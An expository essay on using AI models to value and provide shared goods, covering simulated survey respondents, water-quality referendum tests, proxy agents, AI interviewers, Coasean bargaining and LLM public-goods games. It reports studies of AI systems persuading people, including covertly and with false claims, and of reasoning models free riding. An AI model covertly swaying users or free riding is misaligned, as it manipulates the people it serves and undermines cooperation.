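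A model that predicts the majority can also give a badly wrong total. Suppose that 80 households on a street would each pay 10 for a quiet-Sunday rule, and 20 households like C's would each need 50 in compensation. The values sum to 800 − 1,000 = −200, so the street should reject the rule. A model that always gave the typical household's answer would produce 100 answers of 10, for a total of 1,000. Describing each household to the model might help, but Abdel Haq and colleagues found little improvement when they supplied a respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children, or even the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes.

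The lives in the stories included friends and community work, but nobody had to choose a rule for other people to live under. The detail closest to a shared institution was the year of birth, since someone born in 1912 lived under different laws and customs from someone born in 1955. Birth year affected people's choices too weakly for a useful comparison with the model's choices.

Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using AI models to pilot surveys, for instance to find out which details matter enough to vary. This is fairly safe because real people still answer the final version. Replacing those people with a model is riskier when the subject is a norm that no survey has covered, because researchers have no human answers to check the model against.

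### Invisible characters and blank lines

People's answers depend on how a question is worded, but language models' answers can also depend on characters that people cannot see. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024, revised in 2026) asked language models to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. One model, Muse Glimmer, chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 44%. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised this to 53%. Adding five blank lines lowered another model's probability from 92% to 59%.

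A language model calculates its answer from the exact text it receives, including spaces and line breaks, so small changes to the text can change the answer. To detect this problem, a researcher has to change the wording and see whether the answer changes too. Asking the same question a hundred times does not reveal it, because the text is the same each time.

Mohammadi also measured how much each part of the question contributed to the answer. The method replaces every word with a placeholder, puts the words back one at a time, and records how far each word moves the answer. A word's effect can depend on which others are already there, so the method averages that effect over all the orders in which the words could return. This average is the word's Shapley value.

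For Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together received only 11% of the credit for the answer. The most influential item was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B. Across sixteen versions of the question, the median share for prices and times ranged from 9% to 38%, depending on the model. These shares are lower than they might be because Shapley values average over many versions of the question with most words missing, where a lone price means little. Removing a price from the complete question had an effect several times as large as its Shapley value.

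The same problem affects studies of how models respond to persuasion. Shops write "only $200" to make a price seem small. Mohammadi added "only" to 1,024 versions of the flight question that differed slightly in wording or layout. The word made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429. It made no difference in the other 248. A researcher who tried just one version could have reported any of the three results.

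All four models in this study are open models that anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models may be steadier. But GPT-5.4 also had a bias of this kind. People in the life-story study slightly favoured the first story they saw, whereas the model, when it answered immediately, favoured the second about five times as strongly as people favoured the first. Showing the stories in random order keeps such a bias from favouring any particular life. Researchers cannot randomise away a bias they have not noticed, so they should at least try several wordings and report the range of answers.

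### A water-quality referendum for six models

Alexander and Kling used the survey on rivers in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee basins, and told each language model that it was advising a household of four on how to vote. If one policy includes everything in another and more besides, an adviser who puts a lower value on it is mistaken. A person who does the same may be tired or confused, and economists hesitate to call a preference wrong.

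The survey combined three improvements in water quality with three areas, which were the household's own watershed, a different watershed of the same size, and the whole region, which was about 25 times as large and included the home. This gave nine policies. Alexander and Kling put each policy to each model at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. They asked every question ten times, which made

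9 × 10 × 3 × 10 = 2,700

votes per model, or 16,200 for the six models. They could read all but two of the votes. They recorded their predictions for the income test and for the whole region before collecting the relevant answers.

The simplest test is whether support falls as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, failed this test. In the first round it recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even when a household earning $75,000 would pay $15,000 over the five years. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still recommended yes 87% of the time at the highest tax. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, support fell as the tax rose when the vote concerned a different watershed, but they recommended yes at almost any tax for the household's own. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved as the theory predicts throughout. At $3,000 a year, they recommended yes 0% and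 8% of the time, respectively.

The other tests compared pairs of policies or incomes:

- Reaching at least Level 2 everywhere includes everything that reaching Level 3 does, so it should be worth at least as much. The only exception came from Haiku, and was small enough to be chance.
- An improvement in a different watershed should be worth less than the same improvement at home, which it was in all 33 comparisons that the researchers could score.
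- An improvement across the whole region should be worth at least as much as one in the home watershed alone. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every time, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight comparisons. In one case, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied a value of $919 a year for the region and $1,620 for the small part of it around the home.
- Richer households should be willing to pay at least as much as poorer ones. The value never fell with income in 69 comparisons.

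These passes are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model recommends yes even at $3,000, the value it places on the policy could be anything above that. As a result, many comparisons between policies either passed automatically or could not be scored.

Alexander and Kling then compared the models' values with those of the people who answered the original survey. The table shows the results for raising every area to at least Level 3, with the models' household income set at $75,000, about the human average.

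| Area | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own watershed | $1,220 | $1,184 | $217 |
| A different watershed | $485 | $541 | $95 |
| Whole region | $1,058 | $1,747 | $207 |

Across all nine policies, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human values, and Terra's about six times. The models' values also rose more with income. When income rose by 1%, they rose by 1% to 2.2%, while in surveys of people the increase is usually well under 1%.

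The choice between these figures could easily decide a policy. If raising the home watershed to Level 3 cost each household $600 a year, the human average would be far below that cost, while both models' figures would be about twice as high as the cost.

### Why coherent answers can be wrong

A simple formula shows how a model could pass all these tests without any knowledge of what a household wants. Suppose that it calculates

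value = k × income × size of improvement × closeness,

where the size is larger for Level 2 than for Level 3, and closeness is 1 for any area that includes the home and ½ for one that does not. This value rises with income and with the improvement, and falls for a distant watershed. The model recommends yes whenever the tax is below the value, so support falls as the tax rises. The formula passes every test whether k is 0.01 or 0.1, because the tests compare answers with each other and k affects them all equally. But the second value of k makes clean water worth ten times as much as the first.

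Alexander and Kling similarly warn that a model could follow a learned rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. The models may also have been trained on textbooks about these surveys and learned what a good answer looks like. The researchers left out the name of the water-quality scale to make this less likely, but they could not rule it out.

The human averages come from a survey, and people in such surveys probably exaggerate somewhat what they would give. If so, the averages are too high, and the models' figures are even further from the true values.

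Another way to check an answer is to ask for it in a different form. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest tax a household earning $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it recommended that a poorer household say yes at $3,000. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Each of these methods would give a different value for the rivers.

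The study covers one survey about one good, and it did not test whether listing "Yes" before "No" would change the votes. It also leaves out checks that depend on having something at stake. Economists can compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay, but a model never pays anything. The closest substitute is to see whether a model that manages a household's money acts on its own advice. Researchers could also test whether a model's advice changes when they tell it that the household will follow it, or when they word the question to suggest the answer the user would like.

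### Turning a paragraph into numbers

People often find it easier to describe what they like than to put a number on it. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025), 781 people who did paid tasks on the research website Prolific wrote a short guide for a friend who would choose tasks for them. One wanted tasks that work on a phone, and another wanted to avoid anything about animals. The participants then ranked 50 tasks from best to worst.

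A language model scored every task from 0 to 1 based on each person's description, using a standard method from economics. The method compares getting a task for certain with a lottery between the person's favourite and least favourite tasks. If someone would be equally happy with the task or with a lottery that gives a 70% chance of their favourite and a 30% chance of their least favourite, the task scores 0.7. The answers to these lottery questions are the model's estimates, not people's own responses.

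Rusak and colleagues could check the model's scores only roughly against people's rankings, because most people had not finished ranking. Sorting 50 tasks from a random order takes about 39 moves, but the average person's final list was only 19 moves from their starting order. People had put their favourites at the top and left most of the rest in place. The model's scores still matched the rankings much better than chance, and matched best for the people who put the most effort into ranking.

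Two days later, 704 of the participants came back and chose among up to three tasks, picked for them by three allocation methods. One method went through people in random order and gave each person the highest-ranked task still available on their own list. Another used the model's scores in an artificial market where everyone had the same budget. In the third, each person applied for a single task and risked getting nothing. When many people wanted the same tasks, participants chose the artificial market's task more often than when few did, but they chose the task from their own rankings most often. The experiment therefore does not show that the model's scores work better than asking people directly. The methods also differ in how they share out the tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much the scores contributed.

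These scores could help a person choose among private goods, but an economist could not add them up for a shared one. On the quiet street, C's scores might be 0 for a quiet Sunday and 1 for no rule, while A's are the reverse. C's scores would be the same whether C stood to lose 40 or 4,000, because the scale gives everyone the same distance between best and worst. To compare the residents' values with the warden's wages, the model would have to estimate how much money each resident would give up for quiet, and a paragraph about Sundays may not mention money.

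Language models can also reduce the number of questions people have to answer. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, studied auctions in which people bid for combinations of items. Ten items make 1,023 combinations, too many to ask about one by one. The researchers gave each bidder a proxy agent, an AI system that states preferences on a person's behalf. The proxy could ask an open question, such as what the bidder was looking for. The best design reached a nearly efficient result with as few as one-fifth of the questions a standard method needed. However, the bidders were language models following short written descriptions, and the researchers assumed they would answer honestly.

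### Town budgets without the votes

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a fixed public budget should pay for. The projects are mostly shared goods, such as parks and street safety, so this setting is closer to the quiet-Sunday rule than an auction is. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) used records of 24 such votes that researchers had collected on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each vote had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000.

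Damle and Faltings asked three language models to choose the projects that would give voters the most benefit, measured by the number of approvals. In one version, the models saw all the votes. In another, they saw only the voters' age, sex and education. In the third, they saw votes that GPT-4o had rewritten as ordinary sentences. Damle and Faltings compared the models' choices with those of a simple algorithm that repeatedly funds the project with the most approvals per dollar.

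| Information about the voters | Benefit compared with the algorithm | Answers that followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| All the votes | 67% | 80% |
| Age, sex and education only | 68% | 72% |
| Votes rewritten as sentences | 70% | 75% |

Damle and Faltings conclude that models can infer what a community wants from facts about its members. But the models did badly even when they had the votes, so doing equally badly without the votes is weak evidence for that conclusion. A planner who picked projects at random would also have pleased some voters. Removing the votes lowered the benefit from 90% to 82% for the combination of model and instructions that had made the best use of them.

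Many of the answers also broke the rules, for example by exceeding the budget. In one case, the model's explanation was that it had kept only three projects to stay within $500,000, but its list had five, which cost more than $800,000. The models were from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. A town could also leave the arithmetic to the algorithm and use a model only to interpret what residents had written. This study did not really test that use, because GPT-4o wrote the sentences from clear votes, and residents' real letters to a council are often vague or contradictory.

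The water-quality referendum and these town budgets are the only shared goods in the experiments described so far. The flights, paid tasks and auction items were private goods, and the life stories were about a person's own life. If a model misjudges which task somebody would like, only that person gets a worse task, but if it misjudges C, the whole street gets the wrong rule. Experiments with private goods also leave out some of the hardest features of shared institutions. The four speakers of the dying language would each value a meeting according to who else came, and C would pay to prevent something that others want. Approval votes do not record opposition like C's, since a voter can only support a project or ignore it.

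### The interviewer's influence

A language model that interviews people could help with some of the problems of earlier surveys. The Kansas Arts Commission asked about "an increase" in arts activity without saying what it meant. An AI interviewer could let each resident ask what the increase would be, and check that everyone was imagining the same change. It could ask a speaker of the dying language what the meeting would be worth with three others present, and then with two. But language models are very good at persuading people, so the interviewer could also sway people's answers while explaining the questions.

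*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

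In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Having people make choices with real money therefore does not stop an interviewer from influencing a survey's results.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 factual claims in each conversation, but when the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. This is a problem for valuation surveys, which have to supply a lot of information because most people know little about oil tankers or particle accelerators. A resident who learns what the warden would do may have good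 reason to change their mind, so researchers cannot treat every change of opinion as an error. But they can check the facts in advance and give everyone the same ones.

A chatbot seems to have much less influence when it works covertly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved support for the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

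Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. This is more reassuring about everyday use than about surveys, because someone who agrees to an interview about quiet Sundays has already agreed to discuss that subject. For surveys, the 21 points are therefore the more relevant warning.

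In the town survey of 10,000 households, if an interviewer raised the share voting yes by 21 points at every tax level, the lowest mean consistent with the votes would rise from 46 to 67, and the value of the rule to the town would rise from 460,000 to 670,000. A one-point shift would add only 10,000.

The chatbots in these studies were trying to persuade, and an interviewer that aimed to be neutral should have a smaller effect. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser or another person, or had no discussion. They found the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human, but donations did not differ.

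Advice can change what people do even when nobody is arguing for a cause. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended cutting back, and the conversations changed both people's spending plans and their actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. If an AI interviewer gave every household the same encouragement to be careful with money, people might offer less for any public good, and interviewing more households would not correct the error.

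People may also be less inclined to object to what an AI tells them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants argued about everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in convincing a machine. In the Exxon Valdez survey, many people told the interviewer that the oil companies should pay. People might raise fewer such objections with an AI interviewer, and this could be mistaken for acceptance of the plan.

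*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its effect on all 60 of the British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. An interviewer meant to be neutral has no such intention to disclose, however, and its designers may not know which way it biases answers. Researchers could check by randomly assigning people to a fixed questionnaire or an AI interviewer and comparing their answers.

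Researchers could also ask the same people again later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after their conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If people's willingness to pay fell similarly, their first answer would mostly reflect the interview.

### Why A would still say 60

When the residents' association based its charges on people's reports, A could report a value of 60 instead of 80 and pay 60 instead of 70. An AI interviewer makes it cheaper to ask A and lets A explain the answer more fully, but A can still save 10 by misreporting. A might say that quiet Sundays would be pleasant but that earplugs work almost as well. A good translator would take those words to mean 60. Follow-up questions might catch a careless lie, but A could prepare for them, perhaps with another chatbot's help.

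The research on translators has mostly set this problem aside. Rusak and colleagues mention strategic manipulation as a remaining challenge. Huang and colleagues defend their assumption of honesty by pointing out that governments often use auctions that do not guarantee it. That assumption may be acceptable when a bidder who understates an item's value risks losing it to somebody else. But a person can understate the value of a shared good and still enjoy it, as long as the others report enough to pay for it.

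The association could use simulated respondents to estimate how much A values the good without asking A. If the estimate depended only on things A cannot change, such as age, A would have no reason to lie. But GPT-5.4 predicted individual Americans no better when it knew such facts about them, and an estimate for the typical resident would miss C's objection. The association could improve the estimate by using A's messages and purchases, but A would then have a reason to be careful about what to write and buy, just as residents would misreport if an official used their past reports to set their future charges.

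A more promising approach is to combine a translator with a rule that rewards honesty, such as the pivot mechanism. A would describe what quiet Sundays are worth, the model would turn the description into a net value, and the association would use that value as A's report. Honesty would be in A's interest only if the model translated accurately. If A honestly described a value of 50 and the model produced a report of 25, A would have done better to exaggerate. Letting A see and correct the number before it counts would solve this. A and B would still have to pay the mechanism's taxes, but could avoid them by agreeing to overstate their values.

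## Can AI agents bargain their way to a shared good?

Besides reporting what its user wants, a proxy agent could bargain with other people's agents and close a deal. If every resident of the street had one, the agents might reach an agreement about Sundays without an association, a vote or a tax.

The idea relies on the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain at no cost will reach the efficient outcome, whoever has the legal right at the start. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them often costs more than the dispute is worth. AI agents could make this much cheaper, which would lead to more agreements over shared goods if those costs were the main obstacle.

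### Krier's proposal

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), imagines that everyone has a personal agent that learns their preferences over many conversations. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma charges diesel lorries for entering their street. A lorry's agent pays or picks another route, and the neighbours' agents waive the charge for a woman in labour on her way to hospital.

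Krier applies the same method to the character of a neighbourhood. Suppose a developer wants to put up an ugly building. Today the side with more influence over the planning authority tends to win. Under his scheme, the developer's agent has to find the price at which every homeowner would agree. If the developer will pay it, the building goes up and the homeowners receive compensation.

One homeowner could hold out for an absurd sum, so Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every member receives the same "common clearing price". Krier argues that members do best by entering their true minimum, because an inflated claim may lead the developer to refuse and will not increase the member's payment. People who keep making inflated claims would lose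 voting weight or pay an "option fee", a regular charge proportional to the amount they claim. A group that blocks a project would also have to reimburse people harmed by its decision, such as tenants who face higher rents.

Krier would use prices for commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes for community values. He lists neighbourhood character among the community values, yet he settles the case of the ugly building with prices. Rich homeowners can afford to hold out for more than poor ones when prices decide, but an equal vote would let a majority accept the building without compensating their neighbours.

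He does not expect bargaining to replace the state. Courts would still enforce the agents' contracts, and the law would still determine whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. People usually demand more to give up a right than they would pay to gain it, so the starting right can affect the outcome even if bargaining is free.

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that AI agents reduce transaction costs. An agent can search, negotiate and monitor contracts for little more than the cost of computing, and can carry on many negotiations at once for months. By making it easier to learn what people want, agents could also make some mostly theoretical market designs practical. But most of the paper's examples are private goods, such as houses and jobs, and the researchers consider the net effect on welfare an open empirical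 question.

They also warn of congestion. AI makes job applications so easy to submit that employers receive too many, and applying no longer shows that someone is very interested in the job. A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog similarly objected that some transaction costs carry useful information. A resident who gives up an evening to object at a council meeting shows that the matter is important to them. If agents can object without any effort from residents, a council that receives a thousand objections learns little from each about how much the resident cares.

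### Free negotiation and private values

People can miss a good deal because negotiating costs too much, or because they don't know how much the others value the deal. To separate the two problems, suppose that negotiation costs nothing.

Let the quiet Sunday be a custom that needs no warden, and let B bargain with C alone. B would pay up to 70 for quiet and C needs 40 to accept it, so a deal would create a gain of 30. But B knows only that C's loss lies between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If B's agent makes a final offer of p, C accepts with probability p/100, so B's expected gain is

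(70 − p) × p/100.

This is largest when p is 35. C refuses 35, and both miss the gain.

Exchanging more messages may not help the agents reach a deal, however fast they do it, because C can gain by appearing to lose more than C really does. C's agent can reply that C needs 40, but an agent whose user needed only 10 could send the same reply, so B has no reason to believe it. If B's agent raised its offer after every refusal, C's agent could get more by refusing the early offers.

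### A bargaining club with two members

Krier's club is meant to remove this reason to exaggerate. Suppose only A and B mind the developer's building. A needs at least 40 to accept it, and B needs at least 60. Krier does not give a formula for the common price, but since both must agree and both receive the same amount, it cannot be lower than 60. The club therefore asks the developer for 120.

His argument works for A, who receives 60 whether A claims 40 or 55. But B's claim sets the price, so an honest B receives exactly enough to make up for the building and gains nothing. If B claims 80 and the developer is willing to pay 160, B gains 20.

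Suppose B thinks that the most the developer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 300. If B claims r, the developer has to pay 2r, so B's expected gain is

(r − 60) × (1 − 2r/300).

| B's claim | Chance of a deal | B's gain from a deal | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 47% | 20 | 9.3 |
| 105 | 30% | 45 | 13.5 |
| 130 | 13% | 70 | 9.3 |

B does best by claiming 105, which halves the chance of a deal. A also has a reason to exaggerate, because A does not know that B's minimum is higher and A's claim might set the price.

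Even if every member made an honest claim, the club would still turn away some good projects. A and B together need only 100, but the club asks for 120, so it rejects a developer who would pay 110. The gap can be far larger in a bigger club. If 99 members need 10 each and one needs 1,000, their needs total 1,990, but the club has to ask for 100,000. It could instead pay each member their own claim, but then every member would gain by exaggerating.

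Another option is to base each payment only on other people's claims, as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms do. Suppose the software has the developer's true maximum price, which is 200. Given B's claim of 60, A could have claimed as much as 140 without stopping the deal, so the software pays A 140. By the same reasoning, it pays B 160. Honest claims are now best for both, but the payments total 300, so somebody outside the deal would have to supply the 100 above the developer's maximum.

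The option fee does not solve the problem either. If B has to pay 5% of the amount claimed whether or not the deal succeeds, B's best claim falls only from 105 to about 101. A 60% fee would make claiming 60 better for B than claiming more, but an honest B would then pay 36 and gain nothing. If A still claimed 40, B would do better to hide a genuine objection by claiming zero, paying no fee and accepting an expected loss of about 15 from the building.

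If objectors had to reimburse the tenants who lose out when the building is vetoed, the incentive to exaggerate losses would shift to those tenants.

### Why agreement gets harder in large groups

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that private information can make voluntary agreement almost impossible in a large group. In their model, everyone must agree to a yes-or-no decision, and each person privately knows how much a yes would benefit or harm them. If these benefits and harms are independent across people, then under very mild conditions the chance of an efficient yes falls toward zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everybody knows that yes is the efficient decision.

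The reason is that one person's claim rarely changes the result. Suppose that each household in a town values a rule at either 20 or 0, with equal probability, and that the rule costs 5 per household. The average value is 10, twice the cost. The town adopts the rule if at least half the households claim to value it at 20, and a household that claims 0 pays nothing. A household that values the rule at 20 will pay at most 20 times the chance that its claim decides the result.

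| Households | Chance that one claim decides the result | Most that a household valuing the rule at 20 will pay | Average amount collected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 7.50 | 15 | 14 |
| 100 | 8.0% | 1.59 | 80 | 270 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.16 | 798 | 25,200 |

Four households can cover the cost, but 10,000 can cover only about 3% of it. The larger group could balance its budget by requiring that about 63% of households claim 20, but this would almost never happen if each household had even odds of claiming 20.

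*Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) shows that the most a voluntary scheme can collect grows only with the square root of the number of people, so in the table a hundred times as many households contribute about ten times as much. If the cost of the good grows more slowly than that, a large group can provide it almost efficiently, and 10,000 households could easily pay for a rule that cost 500 in total. If the cost grows faster, the chance of provision falls to zero as the group grows.

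Xi and Xie assume that nobody dislikes the good, but most norms have opponents like C. A town with a hundred times as many people will have roughly a hundred times as many opponents like C, so compensating them will cost roughly a hundred times as much. Voluntary agreement on a norm is therefore likely to fail in a large town, even if the norm needs no wardens.

*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) studies a decision rule chosen for its robustness. It finds that unless nearly everyone places a high value on the good, the chance of providing it again falls to zero as the group grows, even when providing it is efficient.

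None of these proofs depends on negotiation being difficult, so they still hold if AI makes it easier. AI would have to change one of their assumptions, such as the assumption that people's values are independent. Xi and Xie cite a 2008 proof by Kosenok and Severinov that a voluntary scheme can be efficient if people's values are correlated and the organiser knows their exact joint distribution. Language models might learn such correlations from what people write, but the scheme requires far more than a rough prediction.

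### Staying out of the deal

People may refuse to join even when the agents know everyone's values. In *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods*, Saijo and Yamato (2009) point out that earlier work on mechanisms mostly assumed that everyone takes part, although people can free ride by staying out.

In one of their examples, two people have 3 and 4 units of money. If they spend a total of y on the good, the first person's well-being is 2 ln(y) plus the money they have left, and the second's is 3 ln(y) plus theirs. Under Lindahl's charges, they would pay 2 and 3, so y would be 5. If only one person joins, that person pays the same amount as when both join, and the other pays nothing.

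| | Well-being if both join | Well-being from staying out while the other joins |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 4.22 | 5.20 |
| Second person | 5.83 | 6.08 |

Each agent would rather stay out if the other joins, so they will not both join, and spending on the good falls from 5 to 3 or 2. Saijo and Yamato prove that no mechanism satisfying some mild conditions can always give everyone a reason to join. Under Lindahl's charges, cases where everyone would join become rarer as the group grows and eventually vanish.

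Bargaining is more promising for goods that a group provides either whole or not at all. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that efficient participation can be an equilibrium for such goods. If A refuses to take part in the quiet-Sunday deal, B cannot pay for the warden alone, so A loses the quiet too. On a street of ten households that each value the rule at 20, any five could pay the 90 it costs. An agreement among exactly five would hold, because each would know that the rule fails without them. But every household would rather be one of the other five, who get the quiet without paying.

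Such agreements may also be fragile. Saijo and Yamato describe a model by Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson in which people first decide whether to take part and then bargain freely. In this model, even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient outcome. AI agents may therefore fail to secure that outcome even if they reduce these costs to nearly zero.

### Goods that people value for moral reasons

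Many people want distant poverty to fall or factory farming to end, although neither change would affect their own lives. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "moral public goods" for things that many people want for moral reasons. The value people place on them is largely nonuse value. Forethought asks how people might pay for such goods in a far richer future with very advanced AI.

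In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill theirs with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of it instead of one galaxy of simulations. Each of those galaxies is worth a thousandth as much to them, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

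A second example has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's well-being is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g,

where x is what they spend on their own basic needs, y is what they spend on their own simulations, and g is everybody's total spending on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
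| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on simulations adds 0.025 to a person's well-being, while a dollar spent on the shared good adds only five trillionths, so nobody acting alone buys the shared good. If everyone agrees to give one more dollar, g rises by $10 billion and each person gains 0.05, twice what they would gain by spending that dollar on simulations. With fewer than five billion people, the agreement would not be worth making. This is why Forethought wants power to be widely shared, provided people can coordinate.

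### Contracts that depend on other people signing

Forethought at first expected advanced AI to make voluntary contracts for shared goods workable, because AI could reduce transaction costs and make promises more credible. Forethought became much more sceptical after examining assurance contracts, under which people pay only if enough others sign.

If a contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free ride, but a single refusal is enough to make it fail. Suppose each person independently has a 99.9% chance of signing. A contract among 1,000 people then succeeds 37% of the time, while one among 10,000 people succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. If only 90% have to sign, the contract can survive some refusals, but each person can then refuse and hope that enough others sign.

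Forethought models a contract in which 1,000 people can each promise $1 to a shared good, and which takes effect only if at least 900 sign. Each person values a dollar spent on the shared good as much as one cent spent on themselves, so the $900 raised by 900 signers is worth $9 to each person and costs each signer $1. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time.

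Larger groups do well only if the gains are enormous. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1% of their own consumption, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. At 0.001%, it succeeds only 0.001% of the time, even though a successful contract would still give each signer $900 of benefit for every $1 contributed.

The model assumes that people decide separately. Agents that could talk first might draw lots to choose 900 signers and then make the contract depend on all of them. Nobody chosen could free-ride, but the contract would fail if any one of them didn't sign, just as a unanimous contract would.

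A dominant assurance contract also pays signers a small sum if the contract fails. This makes signing more attractive, but Forethought doubts that it helps much. Free riders hope the contract succeeds without them, and the payment does not change what they get if it does. A contract that requires everyone to sign also still fails if one person refuses. Quadratic funding needs a subsidy, which usually comes from taxpayers.

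A more unusual problem arises if people can change their own values. Someone who expects such a contract could stop caring about the good, so that they would refuse to pay and the organiser would leave them out and ask everyone else. If everybody did this, nobody would pay. The organiser could remove the advantage of changing by announcing in advance that the contract must include everyone who has ever cared about the good. But people might change their values before the organiser made that commitment, so the two sides would race to act first.

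With proxy agents, people could get much the same advantage without changing their own minds. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. People often do better by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. On the quiet street, A could set an agent to value the rule at 60, and B could set one to value it at 50. The agents would follow those instructions faithfully and find no deal, because 60 + 50 − 40 is less than the cost of 90. Hadfield and Koh warn that such choices could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys much of the gain from bargaining.

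### The case for taxation

Forethought concludes that governments should tax people to pay for the goods they vote for. A tax does not need everyone's agreement, and people cannot avoid it by ceasing to care about those goods. Forethought therefore argues against a future in which individuals have complete control of their own resources, or in which millions of independent communities have no way to make each other contribute.

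It admits that taxation is a blunt tool. Some people must pay for goods they do not want, while a minority's favourite good may get no funding. Taxation also does not solve the preference revelation problem.

The argument also depends on what people's preferences are like, and Forethought is very uncertain about this. Its main examples assume that the millionth unit of simulations or of the shared good is worth as much as the first. People today seem to behave differently. Many give a roughly fixed share of their income to good causes, even after learning that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others. If people in the future did the same, coordination would not make them spend more on shared goods.

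Sharing wealth widely can even reduce that spending. Suppose each person keeps one unit and gives away the rest. A single owner of 1,000 units would give 999, while a hundred people with 10 units each would give 900 in total. People might also coordinate on something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

### Free riding by AI agents

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models behave in a public goods game, with seven copies of the same model playing together for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put some of them into a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Before contributing, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. The researchers did not tell the agents whether to cooperate.

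| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | How often players gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

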